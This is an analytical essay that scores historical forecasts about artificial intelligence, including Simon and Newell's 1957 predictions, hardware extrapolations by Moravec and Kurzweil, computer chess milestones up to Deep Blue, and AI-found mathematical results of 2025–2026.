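The table treats the event as not having happened by 2026, though a generous reader could call some existing system a really useful artificial brain and so count the event forecast in 1959 as having happened. The forecast dates did not move steadily. The date forecast in 1962 is a year earlier than the one forecast in 1959, and "more probable than not" by 2000 is compatible with a best guess of 1978. The one clear change is from 1978 to 1994, a delay of 16 years between forecasts made eight years apart, or about two years for every year that passed.

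In 1962, Good expected a great deal from machine size alone. He reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only a million of them in human form, so the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the cost, one could then build a baby, and for a few per cent more, a baby Newton, which people would educate and ask to design its successor.

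Good said his lizard would be unable to play draughts. Programmers had a computer playing draughts in the 1950s, long before anyone could build a robot that moved and saw as well as a lizard. Good's order made sense for evolution, but engineers worked in almost the reverse order.

### Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

Muehlhauser found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men extrapolated the growth of computer power until it matched their estimates of the brain's. In this method, the forecaster estimates how many calculations a brain does each second, plots how many calculations per second a given sum of money has bought in past years, and extends the trend to the year when that sum will buy as many as the brain does.

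In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by comparing the retina with computer programs that did similar work, such as detecting edges, and scaling the result up to the whole brain. He arrived at about 10¹³ calculations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

Both milestones came earlier than forecast. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a machine of about that speed from 1,100 Apple desktop computers for about $5 million, and in 2017 a single $699 graphics card reached it. The time ratios are 0.68 and 0.69, so these are among the few forecasts in the history of AI that were too cautious. Neither Virginia Tech's machine nor a games computer with that graphics card had anything like a human mind.

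Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote in a 1993 essay that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He relied mainly on the steady improvement of hardware, though he also listed other routes, including links between people and computers. The thirty years ended in 2023. If nobody had the means by 2026, that claim is at least three years late, and the ratio of actual to predicted time is at least 1.1. He was right that superhuman intelligence would not arrive before 2005, and his range runs until 2030. The range is more useful for scoring than a single date because it shows which outcomes would have surprised him.

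Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has the most explicit arithmetic. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy a trillion calculations a second by 2009 and the equivalent of one human brain by 2019. The 2009 prediction was right if graphics cards count, since some costing a few hundred dollars could do that many. An ordinary processor was at least ten times slower. The 2019 prediction was wrong, since a $1,000 graphics card then did about 13 trillion ordinary calculations a second, roughly 1,500 times too slow.

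Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 2,000 times Moravec's. A factor of 2,000 is about 11 doublings, so if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, the two estimates give dates only 16 or 17 years apart. This helps to explain why people who extrapolated hardware were so confident, since they could be wrong about the brain by a factor of a thousand and still be only 15 years out. The dates are much more sensitive to the doubling time. If it lengthened to three years, the same 11 doublings would take 33 years.

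Armstrong and Sotala find another weakness in how Kurzweil reached his dates. He grouped biological evolution, technology and computing under one "Law of Time and Chaos", with Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) as a key input. Moore's law has strong evidence behind it, but they write that the main evidence for the broader law is Kurzweil's own expertise.

#### Who graded Kurzweil

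In 2010 Kurzweil graded his own 147 predictions for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, or 86% together. The volunteers who assessed the book's 172 statements for Armstrong judged no more than about half of them true. A later group found his predictions for 2019 even less accurate.

Part of the gap comes from how the predicted event was defined. Kurzweil often predicted that a technology would be in everyday use, but he tended to count the prediction as correct if the technology existed or would be on sale within a year or two. Mullins's flying cars raise the same problem, and here it favours Kurzweil because he was grading himself. The volunteers had less at stake, so their grades deserve more weight, although they were judging vague sentences from memory and quick searches.

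Kurzweil's best-known prediction is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. If the three-player games of 2025 count, it came true four years early, and its ratio of 0.87 is better than that of Turing's forecast about the same game. But in 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on a much harder version, in which judges interview each contestant for two hours. The prediction is unresolved on those terms.

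### What enough computing left out

Claude Shannon recognized that hardware alone would not be enough before most of these forecasters had written. In 1961 he was almost certain that engineers would shrink circuits dramatically within a decade, and he thought the hardware would probably be available if somebody solved the theoretical problem of designing a different kind of computer. In his 1963 article he wrote that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them to simulate a brain.

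The later record of the imitation game supports him. Home computers had Turing's 125 megabytes by about 2000, but for more than twenty years nobody could make them play well enough. The program that succeeded had learned from text, which is closer to Turing's idea of educating a child machine than to having sixty programmers write the rules. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 bits each fill about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, some 6,500 times the 10⁹ bits in Turing's forecast. His figure was therefore far too low for the method that worked, although a smaller program that fits in 10⁹ bits might still be possible.

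The extrapolations from the brain had a similar omission, because they counted the calculations needed to run a mind but not those needed to produce one. Meta reported that training LLaMa-3.1-405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. A computer running at Moravec's figure of 10¹³ calculations a second would need some 120,000 years to do that many. Children learn in a couple of decades with the brain they have, so a better learning method might need fewer calculations. But the date would then depend on when somebody finds that method, and nobody can predict that from a graph of computer prices.

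To win the game, GPT-4.5 needed instructions to play a shy young person. Without them, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA with either group of participants, although its hardware and training were the same.

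## Scoring Simon and Newell's four predictions for 1967

Simon and Newell based their four predictions on the success of their Logic Theorist, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated from the falling price of computing. All four predictions had a ten-year deadline. Each needs its own test, although people usually quote them together, and the one about mathematics contains several claims.

### The talk and its wording

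Simon gave the talk on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to plan things like production and transport. Simon and Newell describe the text as joint work in the printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), so the predictions belong to both men.

Simon began by dividing managers' problems into two kinds. Well-structured problems, such as scheduling a factory, are ones a planner can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most are ill structured, such as drafting a sick-leave policy, where the executive is looking for words and the goal is vague. Simon told his audience that computers could now solve some ill-structured problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing an answer, but he warned that successful examples were "still very few". Besides the Logic Theorist, he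 mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, one that designed small electric motors, and the ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music.

He then predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would also "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" and write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value". Finally, psychologists would express most of their theories as computer programs, or as qualitative statements "about the characteristics of computer programs". He added that machines would handle the full range of problems the human mind can "in a visible future", a timeframe too vague to score.

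Later writers have changed the predictions' wording in ways that affect the score. Conversable Economist, a blog that reprints long passages of the talk, cuts the fourth prediction off after "qualitative statements". That version could hardly have failed, since most psychological theories in 1957 were already qualitative statements. Colton, in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, quotes the theorem prediction without the word "new". Beeson, in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, paraphrases the same prediction without "important" and dates the predictions to 1956. Moving the starting year by one changes each ratio below by only 0.1, but dropping "important" can change one of them by 3.

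### What the Logic Theorist had done

The Logic Theorist searched for proofs in elementary logic by working backwards from the statement it had to prove. To prove B, for example, it could search its memory for a known statement of the form "A implies B" and then try to prove A.

In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) tested the Logic Theorist on *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic. They gave the program the axioms and then the first 52 theorems of the second chapter to prove, in order. It proved 38 of them, or 73%. About half the proofs took less than a minute, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. Once the program had proved a theorem, it could use that theorem in later proofs. With the earlier theorems in memory, it proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds.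 It failed when the experimenters cleared its memory, but succeeded in fifteen minutes when they restored one useful theorem.

The program found a more elegant proof of theorem 2.85 than Whitehead and Russell's. Russell wrote to Simon in November 1956 that he was delighted. According to Colton, the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* refused a paper on this proof because it listed the program as a co-author.

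Simon and Newell had some reason to be excited. They estimated that a program that tried every possibility in turn would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes, so it had succeeded through good rules of thumb rather than speed. They also thought that the programs a person follows to solve a mathematical problem and to choose a chess move are similar in many respects. If that was right, success in logic was evidence about chess and perhaps about composing music too. This helps explain how one program for elementary logic could lead to predictions about music and psychology.

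But the theorems were about as hard as high-school geometry, and people had proved them decades earlier. Newell and colleagues also noticed that the program's running time rose steeply, "perhaps exponentially", with each extra step in a proof. The ten-second proof of Theorem 2.12 had one step and the fifteen-minute proof had three, so each extra step multiplied the time by about nine. At that rate a ten-step proof would take some 200 years. Two timings are far too few to establish a rate, but they show how a program could do well on short proofs and have no prospect of finding long ones.

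### Bellman's objection

The mathematician Richard Bellman, who worked at RAND like Newell, wrote to the journal within months. His letter, *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (Bellman 1958), offered would-be prophets a sarcastic "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." He also objected to Simon's claim that machines already existed "that think, that learn, and that create". According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, he thought it irresponsible to use such words about machines without carefully stating what they meant.

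In *Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summed up Bellman's charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered them in turn. They wrote that they had not defined the words he complained about because they meant exactly what people mean when they apply those words to human behaviour. This doesn't answer Bellman, since nobody had an agreed test for thinking in people either. The four predictions are much easier to test than claims that use those words. If Bellman meant that the predictions would not come true by 1967, he was right about chess, theorems and psychology, and probably about music.

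### An important new theorem

The second prediction requires a computer to "discover and prove" a new and important theorem. Colton takes this to mean that the computer must propose the theorem as well as prove it, and he concluded that no computer had done both for an important theorem by 2002. But earlier in the talk, Simon had used "discover" to mean finding a proof of a given theorem, as opposed to verifying an existing proof. His usage suggests a looser test, in which people may pose the question as long as the computer finds the proof.

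Importance is harder to settle. Colton reasonably counts a result as important if it is useful in its own field, for instance because many other results follow from it, or if it reveals an unusual connection between seemingly unrelated areas.

#### Candidates before 1996

One candidate for the predicted new theorem appeared before the deadline. In 1966, a user steering an interactive theorem prover called SAM towards a proof of a known theorem noticed that an equation SAM had derived answered a related open question. The result was new, but it took a person to recognise what it meant, and the question was a specialist one.

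The four-colour theorem is clearly important. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ, and mathematicians had failed to prove it since the nineteenth century. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof on 21 June 1976. They showed that any counterexample would have to contain one of a limited set of map fragments (1,936 at first, later 1,476), and a computer took about 1,200 hours to check that none of the fragments could occur in a counterexample. Beeson does not count the proof, because the computer only checked cases. That slightly understates the computer's part, since Appel and Haken also used it to establish the set of fragments, according to experimentalmath.info, a website on computing in mathematics. But they planned the proof themselves.

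AM, a program Douglas Lenat completed in the same year, had almost the opposite weakness. It began with simple concepts about sets and used heuristics to combine them into new concepts and conjectures that looked interesting. It arrived at prime numbers and well-known conjectures about them, but it proved nothing, and mathematicians already knew its best results. Colton leaves it out of his survey of programs that had added to mathematics.

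In the early 1990s William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory used a theorem prover called Otter to look for shorter axioms for groups, a basic structure in algebra. Possible axioms were generated exhaustively, and Otter showed that some were equivalent to the standard set. Colton accepts that a computer discovered and proved these results, and doubts only that mathematicians would call them important.

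#### EQP and the Robbins conjecture

The candidate that Beeson accepts is McCune's next success. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins conjectured that three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. The third is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

If "+" means "or" and "n" means "not", the equation means that "x or y" and "x or not y" are both true exactly when x is true. It is easy to show that Boolean algebra satisfies the equation, but hard to show that everything satisfying the three equations is a Boolean algebra. Robbins could not prove this, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students later worked on it.

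In the early 1980s Steve Winker showed, with some insight from computer searches, that a Robbins algebra is Boolean if it has two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) describes how a program called EQP proved that such a pair exists. McCune gave EQP the Robbins equation and the assumption that no such pair existed, and it searched for a contradiction. It produced new equations by substituting equals for equals, treated x + y and y + x as the same, and discarded any equation above a set size. It reached a contradiction on 10 October 1996, after about eight days on one processor. It used about 30 megabytes of memory, some 1,500 times the fast storage of the computer that ran the Logic Theorist.

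The proof was fifteen lines long. EQP could not record it in a form suitable for automatic checking, so McCune used it to guide Otter to a proof of the same theorem. A very simple program then checked Otter's proof. Beeson says Simon's prediction was fulfilled on 10 December, but that is the date the *New York Times* reported the result.

The Robbins result was new, and the machine found the decisive proof, but the result's importance is doubtful. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* mentions a few theoretical applications, to the size of axiom systems, and no practical ones. The problem was famous because it was short and had resisted good mathematicians, but that doesn't make the result useful or mean that it made an unexpected connection.

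Simon complained to Colton that progress was slow because researchers had largely given up heuristics for methods that are guaranteed to find a proof eventually but may take far too long. (Colton dates the remark to 2002, but Simon died in 2001.) Colton thinks the complaint a little unfair, since some provers did use heuristics. He puts more weight on mathematicians' lack of interest and on researchers having worked much less on programs that propose theorems than on programs that prove them.

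#### The results of 2025 and 2026

It can be hard to tell whether a proof is new. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price gave GPT-5.2 some of the problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced that the model had solved Problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. Their next success, in January 2026, was Problem 728. Nobody could find an earlier proof, but the problem was minor.

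The unit distance problem was a major one. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, a square grid gives about 2n, and a rescaled grid does slightly better. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton later showed that δ can be 0.014.

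This result passes all three tests. It was new, and since most mathematicians had expected the opposite answer, the model found the theorem as well as its proof. It also meets the standard of importance that Colton had set long before, because it applied algebraic number theory to a seemingly unrelated geometric question. Within weeks, four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, was more reserved, giving "a moderated yes" when asked whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better.

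OpenAI says the model worked alone, but it had a commercial interest in that claim and published only an abridged version of the model's reasoning. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, though, and there is no sign that a person supplied its main idea.

Bigger claims and more disputes followed in the autumn. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that mathematicians had been circulating rumours about the proof's origins and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. OpenAI supplied a version of the proof that a computer could check. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that this version did not match the written paper, although Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does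 not add up* reports that he thinks the checked version does solve the problem. In November a committee of five physicists accepted that half of another famous problem, on the equations behind particle physics, had been solved, while admitting that they did not fully understand the model's 1,147-page proof. These disputes do not affect Simon's score, because all the results date from 2026.

| Candidate | New? | Important? | The machine's part | Delay | Time ratio |
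|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, 1966 | yes | doubtful | derived an equation whose use a person noticed | −1 | 0.9 |
| Four-colour theorem, 1976 | yes | yes | helped build the list of cases and checked them | 9 | 1.9 |
| AM, 1976 | no | partly | proposed conjectures without proof | 9 | 1.9 |
| Otter's group axioms, 1992 | yes | doubtful | proved which axioms worked | 25 | 3.5 |
| Robbins conjecture, 1996 | yes | doubtful | found the decisive proof | 29 | 3.9 |
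| Unit distance problem, 2026 | yes | yes | found the answer and the proof | 59 | 6.9 |

The ratio ranges from 0.9 to 6.9, depending on the candidate. Only SAM's equation would make the prediction a success, and it is a poor match for "important". A scorer who keeps to Simon's words should use 2026. Someone who considers a famous open problem important enough can defend 1996, but even then the prediction took almost four times as long as Simon and Newell allowed.

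### Music that critics value

The music prediction may have been nearly true when Simon made it. He told his audience that "a competent judge" had found the ILLIAC's music aesthetically interesting. If one judge were enough, and "interesting" meant having considerable value, the prediction would have come true in 1957, and its time ratio would be 0. But Simon predicted acceptance by critics, in the plural, so he evidently thought it had not yet come true.

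Beeson's main example is the music of David Cope's programs, which he says professors of music cannot tell from Mozart, Beethoven or Bach. He dates the chess, music and theorem successes to within a few years of one another, about forty years after the prediction, or around four times the predicted ten years. He adds that Simon's standard for music was much lower than this and that computers met it "much earlier", but he gives no year. *General AI and the principle of optimism*, a 2019 post on the blog Acquisition Talk, takes the opposite view, that computers can write music but nobody listens to it.

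More research would not settle this disagreement, because Simon did not specify how many critics had to approve or whether they should know that a computer had written the piece. A listener who mistakes a program's chorale for Bach may praise it, then think less of it after learning its source. It is also unclear how much selection by the programmer is allowed, since a person who picks the best of a hundred outputs has done some of a composer's work. The fairest score is a range from 0 to about 4, with a note that the position within it depends on the critics' judgement, not the machine's ability.

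### Psychology written as programs

The psychology prediction had plainly failed by 1967. It was about what psychologists would do, so it could have failed even if machines had improved as fast as Simon hoped. Gigerenzer and Goldstein reviewed the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder George Miller was sympathetic to Simon's approach. They found few papers on computer simulation in the 1960s, and the centre had run no simulations of thinking by 1969. One reason was frustration with the equipment. In an average week in 1965–66, debugging and maintenance took up 56 of the 83 hours the centre's computer was in use.

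Even in Simon's own department, most of the younger psychologists whom he, Newell and a colleague tried to recruit "did not become believers", although the three had money for computer simulation from about 1961. Simon later agreed with Gigerenzer and Goldstein that psychologists adopted the idea slowly because they were unfamiliar with computers, and that personal computers led to its wider adoption.

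The later score depends on the second half of the sentence, which the blog cut short. Few psychologists ever wrote their theories as working programs, but after personal computers reached laboratories in the late 1970s, many came to describe the mind as processing information. Such descriptions might count as qualitative statements about programs. If they do, and if "psychology" means the study of thinking, the prediction came true in about 1980 and the ratio is 2.3. But Simon wrote "most theories in psychology", which includes theories of personality, child development and social behaviour. On that reading the prediction is probably still unfulfilled, with a ratio of at least 6.9. A scorer could narrow the gap by sampling journal articles from each decade and counting, but would still have to decide which verbal theories are really about programs.

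### Simon's defence

Simon never withdrew the predictions. In September 1998, William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Buffalo, asked him for the source of the chess prediction. In their exchange, Simon called all four "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998).

Simon had some grounds for satisfaction by then. EQP had proved the Robbins conjecture, and IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who had said in 1957 that no machine would ever do these things would look worse than Simon does. But he had set a deadline of 1967, and at least three of the four predictions had failed by then. He can call them successful only by treating them as claims about what was possible, which are much safer than predictions with a deadline.

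The reasons Simon gave in 1957 have not held up well either. He expected computers to succeed by using the rules of thumb that people use. Deep Blue won largely by calculating very quickly, and EQP found its proof by a long mechanical search. Simon had an answer to this too. He wrote in 1991 that he and Newell had wanted to simulate human problem solving and "not simply" to show that computers could solve hard problems. That is a fair account of their research, but three of the four predictions were about what computers would achieve.

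## Dating the outcome of the chess forecasts

The outcome of Simon and Newell's chess prediction is easier to date than those of their other three, because nobody disputes who won a game. But a scorer still has to choose whether to count the first time a computer beat the world champion in a game, the first time one won a match, or the point when computers could win nearly every time, and these happened years apart.

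### Why a program cannot calculate the whole game

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) described the method that nearly all later chess programs used in some form. The program builds a tree of possible games by listing its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers, and so on for a set number of turns. It scores each final position, mainly by counting the pieces (a queen is worth 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1). It then works backwards, taking the lowest score at each of the opponent's turns and the highest at each of its own, to find the move that leaves it best off against the strongest replies.

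The tree grows too fast for any machine to finish it. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves. If a turn is one move by one player, the number of lines is

30⁴ = 810,000 after four turns

30⁸ ≈ 6.6 × 10¹¹ after eight turns

This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ variations for a game of 40 moves by each player. A machine that checked a million variations a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

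A program therefore has to stop early or ignore some moves. Shannon called a program "type A" if it follows every line to the same depth, and "type B" if it picks out promising moves and follows forcing lines further. He calculated that a type A program looking six turns ahead would take over 16 minutes a move, even at a million positions a second, and would still play weakly. He preferred type B because good players are selective, and cited an experiment in which a chess master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move.

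Shannon missed alpha-beta pruning, a shortcut that lets a program score far fewer positions and still make the same choice as a full search. Suppose a program has found one move that keeps the game level, and then finds that the opponent can answer another move by winning a rook. It can reject that second move without examining any more replies, since it is already worse. If the program tries the best moves first, it needs to score only about 1.6 million positions to look eight turns ahead. McCarthy, in a passage reprinted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, remarked that people play this way but that Turing, Shannon and other early chess programmers did not notice it.

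### The forecasts from 1950 to 1978

Shannon gave no date for when a program would become champion. He expected a type B program to play "a fairly strong game" at about human speed, which is too vague to score.

Simon and Newell's chess program gave little support to their ten-year forecast of 1957. Hans Berliner, a strong player who later built chess machines, recalled laughing at the forecast because he had read about the program and saw nothing close to master-level play. He gave this account after Simon's death and misdated the talk, so it is weaker evidence than a written forecast from 1957 would be. But he was right about the program. In 1967, when the forecast fell due, the best program was MIT's Mac Hack, which was better than most casual players, according to *A Short History of Computer Chess* (Marsland, 1990).

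McCarthy made a more modest forecast in August 1968, after losing a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, at a conference in Edinburgh. Levy and Newborn (1982) report in *The Levy Bet* that McCarthy thought a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet £500 that none would, and McCarthy and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, each took half the bet. Levy was earning £895 a year at the time, according to Ginger_GM's *The History of Computer Chess*. ChessBase's *Computer chess history* instead describes the forecast as a claim that a computer would beat the world champion, which would have been much rasher.

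Levy won the bet in Toronto in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, running on a Cyber 176 computer, 3½ to 1½, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. But he lost the fourth game, almost exactly ten years after the bet. If McCarthy meant only that a program could win a game against Levy, his forecast came true on time. However, the two men had bet on a match, and no program won a match against Levy until December 1989, when Deep Thought, which graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University had built, won all four games. By that standard the forecast was 11 years late, with a time ratio of 2.1.

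Levy made his own forecasts in 1973, in a passage reprinted on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap. He wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, and he was right, with a year to spare. He was also "tempted to speculate" that no program would become an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before 2000, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. Deep Thought was playing above International Master level by 1989, although the chess authorities do not give titles to machines. His forecast about an electronic world champion held until 1997.

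### Prizes and later forecasts

In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin set up three prizes for chess programs. The prizes help date the outcomes of the chess forecasts because Fredkin fixed the conditions in advance and Carnegie Mellon, as trustee, decided when a program had met them. Belle, a machine from Bell Laboratories, won $5,000 in 1983 for reaching the American rating of master. Deep Thought won $10,000 in August 1989 for reaching a rating of 2500, roughly that of a grandmaster. The last prize, $100,000, was for a program that beat the world champion.

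In 1984, experts on a panel in San Francisco still disagreed widely about when a computer would be "the unassailed expert on chess". Marsland, a panelist, reports that Monty Newborn said in five years, while Tony Scherzer and Bob Hyatt said about the end of the century. Ken Thompson, one of Belle's builders, thought it inevitable but gave no date. Marsland said "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known".

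In January 1988, a journalist asked the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he replied, according to Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), who built the chess computer Deep Thought. Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen that November, so Kasparov's forecast failed 11 years before its deadline.

By then most forecasters expected a computer champion soon. In 1989 McCarthy thought it plausible that programs could beat the champion within ten years, probably with special chess hardware. COMPUTE!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) reported a forecast by Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery that a computer would be champion within four years. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil expected computers to beat the best human players by 2000. He later wrote that the trend he had used pointed to 1998.

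### Deep Blue

IBM hired members of the Deep Thought team and paid for a successor, Deep Blue. In February 1996, Deep Blue played Kasparov in Philadelphia and won the first game, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion at normal tournament speed. Kasparov won the match 4–2. Deep Blue won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½–2½. Peterson (1997) writes in *Silicon Champions of the Game* that the last game took little more than an hour and ended after Kasparov fell into a trap.

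The 1997 version of Deep Blue used 480 special chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. According to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, this was 4,000 times the speed of ChipTest, the team's first machine. Deep Blue would still have needed almost an hour to score all 6.6 × 10¹¹ positions eight turns ahead, and players have only about three minutes per move. It used alpha-beta pruning to avoid most of that work, then followed forcing lines, such as series of checks and captures, much further than other lines.

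Deep Blue won mostly by searching, though its chips also scored positions on thousands of features and grandmasters helped prepare its opening moves. Shannon had foreseen this. Although he favoured examining only selected lines of play, he advised programmers to rely more on "brutal calculation" than people do, because computers are fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns.

### Which date counts

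| Event | Year | Delay | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program beats Kasparov in a fast game | 1994 | 27 | 3.7 |
| Deep Blue wins a game at tournament speed | 1996 | 29 | 3.9 |
| Deep Blue wins a match | 1997 | 30 | 4.0 |
| Programs are clearly stronger than champions | 2006 | 39 | 4.9 |

The table compares the date of each event with 1967, when Simon and Newell's forecast fell due. The best choice for the year the forecast came true is 1997, when Deep Blue won its match against Garry Kasparov. Chess players usually decide their championship by a match, and the Fredkin trustees paid out the last prize that summer, as the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize* reported. By that date, the forecast came true 30 years late and took four times as long as Simon and Newell had allowed.

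The case for a later date is that the match was short and close. Deep Blue won by a single point over six games, Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that analysts soon thought he could have drawn, and IBM refused him a rematch. Five years later, the journal of the computer-games association still carried a discussion of the two sides titled *On Equal Footing*. Champions drew matches with programs in 2002 and 2003. The matter was largely settled only in 2006, when the program Deep Fritz beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2. The later date fits the question that the 1984 panel discussed better than it fits Simon's forecast, since a program can be champion without being unbeatable.

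Simon's proviso about rules that bar machines was a sensible precaution. *CHINOOK The World Man-Machine Checkers Champion* (Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues, 1996) reports that the American and English federations refused to sanction the draughts program Chinook's challenge to the champion, Marion Tinsley, because they did not want a computer playing for a human title. No computer has ever held the official chess title either, and Deep Blue's matches were exhibitions. On a strict reading, the forecast is void and Simon could not claim Deep Blue as a success, although he did so in 1998. The more natural reading is that the proviso excuses a computer that is good enough but not allowed to play. No such computer existed in 1967, so the proviso does not excuse the forecast's failure.

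### Expert judgement and rating trends

Chess players have ratings based on their results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. Programs that play rated people get ratings too, so a forecaster can plot those ratings over time and extend the line until it reaches the champion's rating.

The two smaller Fredkin prizes provide enough data for a rough extrapolation. Belle reached a master's rating of 2200 in 1983, and Deep Thought had reached 2500 by 1989, a gain of 50 points a year. Time's *In Chicago Playing Hitech Computer Chess* gives a rating between the two, 2376, for Berliner's machine Hitech. Kasparov's rating was about 2800, which a computer gaining 50 points a year would reach in 1995. American ratings ran up to 100 points higher than international ones, and allowing for the full 100 points moves the date to 1997. Kurzweil did much the same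 calculation with a gain of about 45 points a year, but anyone who repeats it now chooses the data knowing the outcome.

| Forecast | Due date | Time ratio, match of 1997 | Time ratio, superiority by 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Newborn, 1984 | 1989 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Scherzer and Hyatt, 1984 | 2000 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| McCarthy, 1989 | 1999 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Adams, 1990 | 1994 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
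| Kurzweil, 1990, from ratings | 2000 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Kurzweil's forecast came within three years of the match, but so did Scherzer and Hyatt's, which they made six years earlier and apparently without a formula. One success is weak evidence that trends predict better than experts. Still, the experts who gave forecasts in 1984 gave answers from 1989 to never, and they could have seen from the ratings that 1989 was much too early. Simon and Newell had no rating trend to consult, because no program had a rating in 1957.

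The trend held because search speed grew exponentially over time, while the work needed grew exponentially with each extra turn of lookahead. Search speed rose 4,000-fold between the mid-1980s and 1997, doubling about once a year. With good pruning, looking one turn further ahead takes about √30, or 5.5, times as much work, so this increase let programs look about five more turns ahead. They gained these turns at a steady rate, and each one raised a program's rating by a fairly similar amount. Meanwhile, the best human ratings rose slowly, so the target hardly moved.

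Chess programmers already had a method that improved with faster hardware, and chess ratings measured the skill being forecast. Moravec and Kurzweil had neither advantage when they extrapolated from computer power to human-level AI.

### Chess as a key to intelligence

Many early researchers wanted a chess champion because they thought it would teach them how intelligence works. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, describe this belief as an explicit faith among the young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s. Those researchers expected to find general principles in chess and apply them to other problems.

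Deep Blue was such a machine, but the promised insight did not follow. It could play only chess, and its methods did not carry over to other board games. In Go, a player has roughly 250 legal moves, so four turns give about 3.9 billion lines, compared with 810,000 in chess, and positions are much harder to score by counting. McCarthy concluded that the ideas that work for chess are inadequate for Go.

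The 1958 sentence required only a successful chess machine, so Deep Blue counts as a test of the claim even though it did not play the way people do. Simon and his colleagues did want to understand human thinking, and one could argue that a program that played like a person would have revealed more about it. But if only such a program counted, the claim would still be untested after forty years of work on chess.

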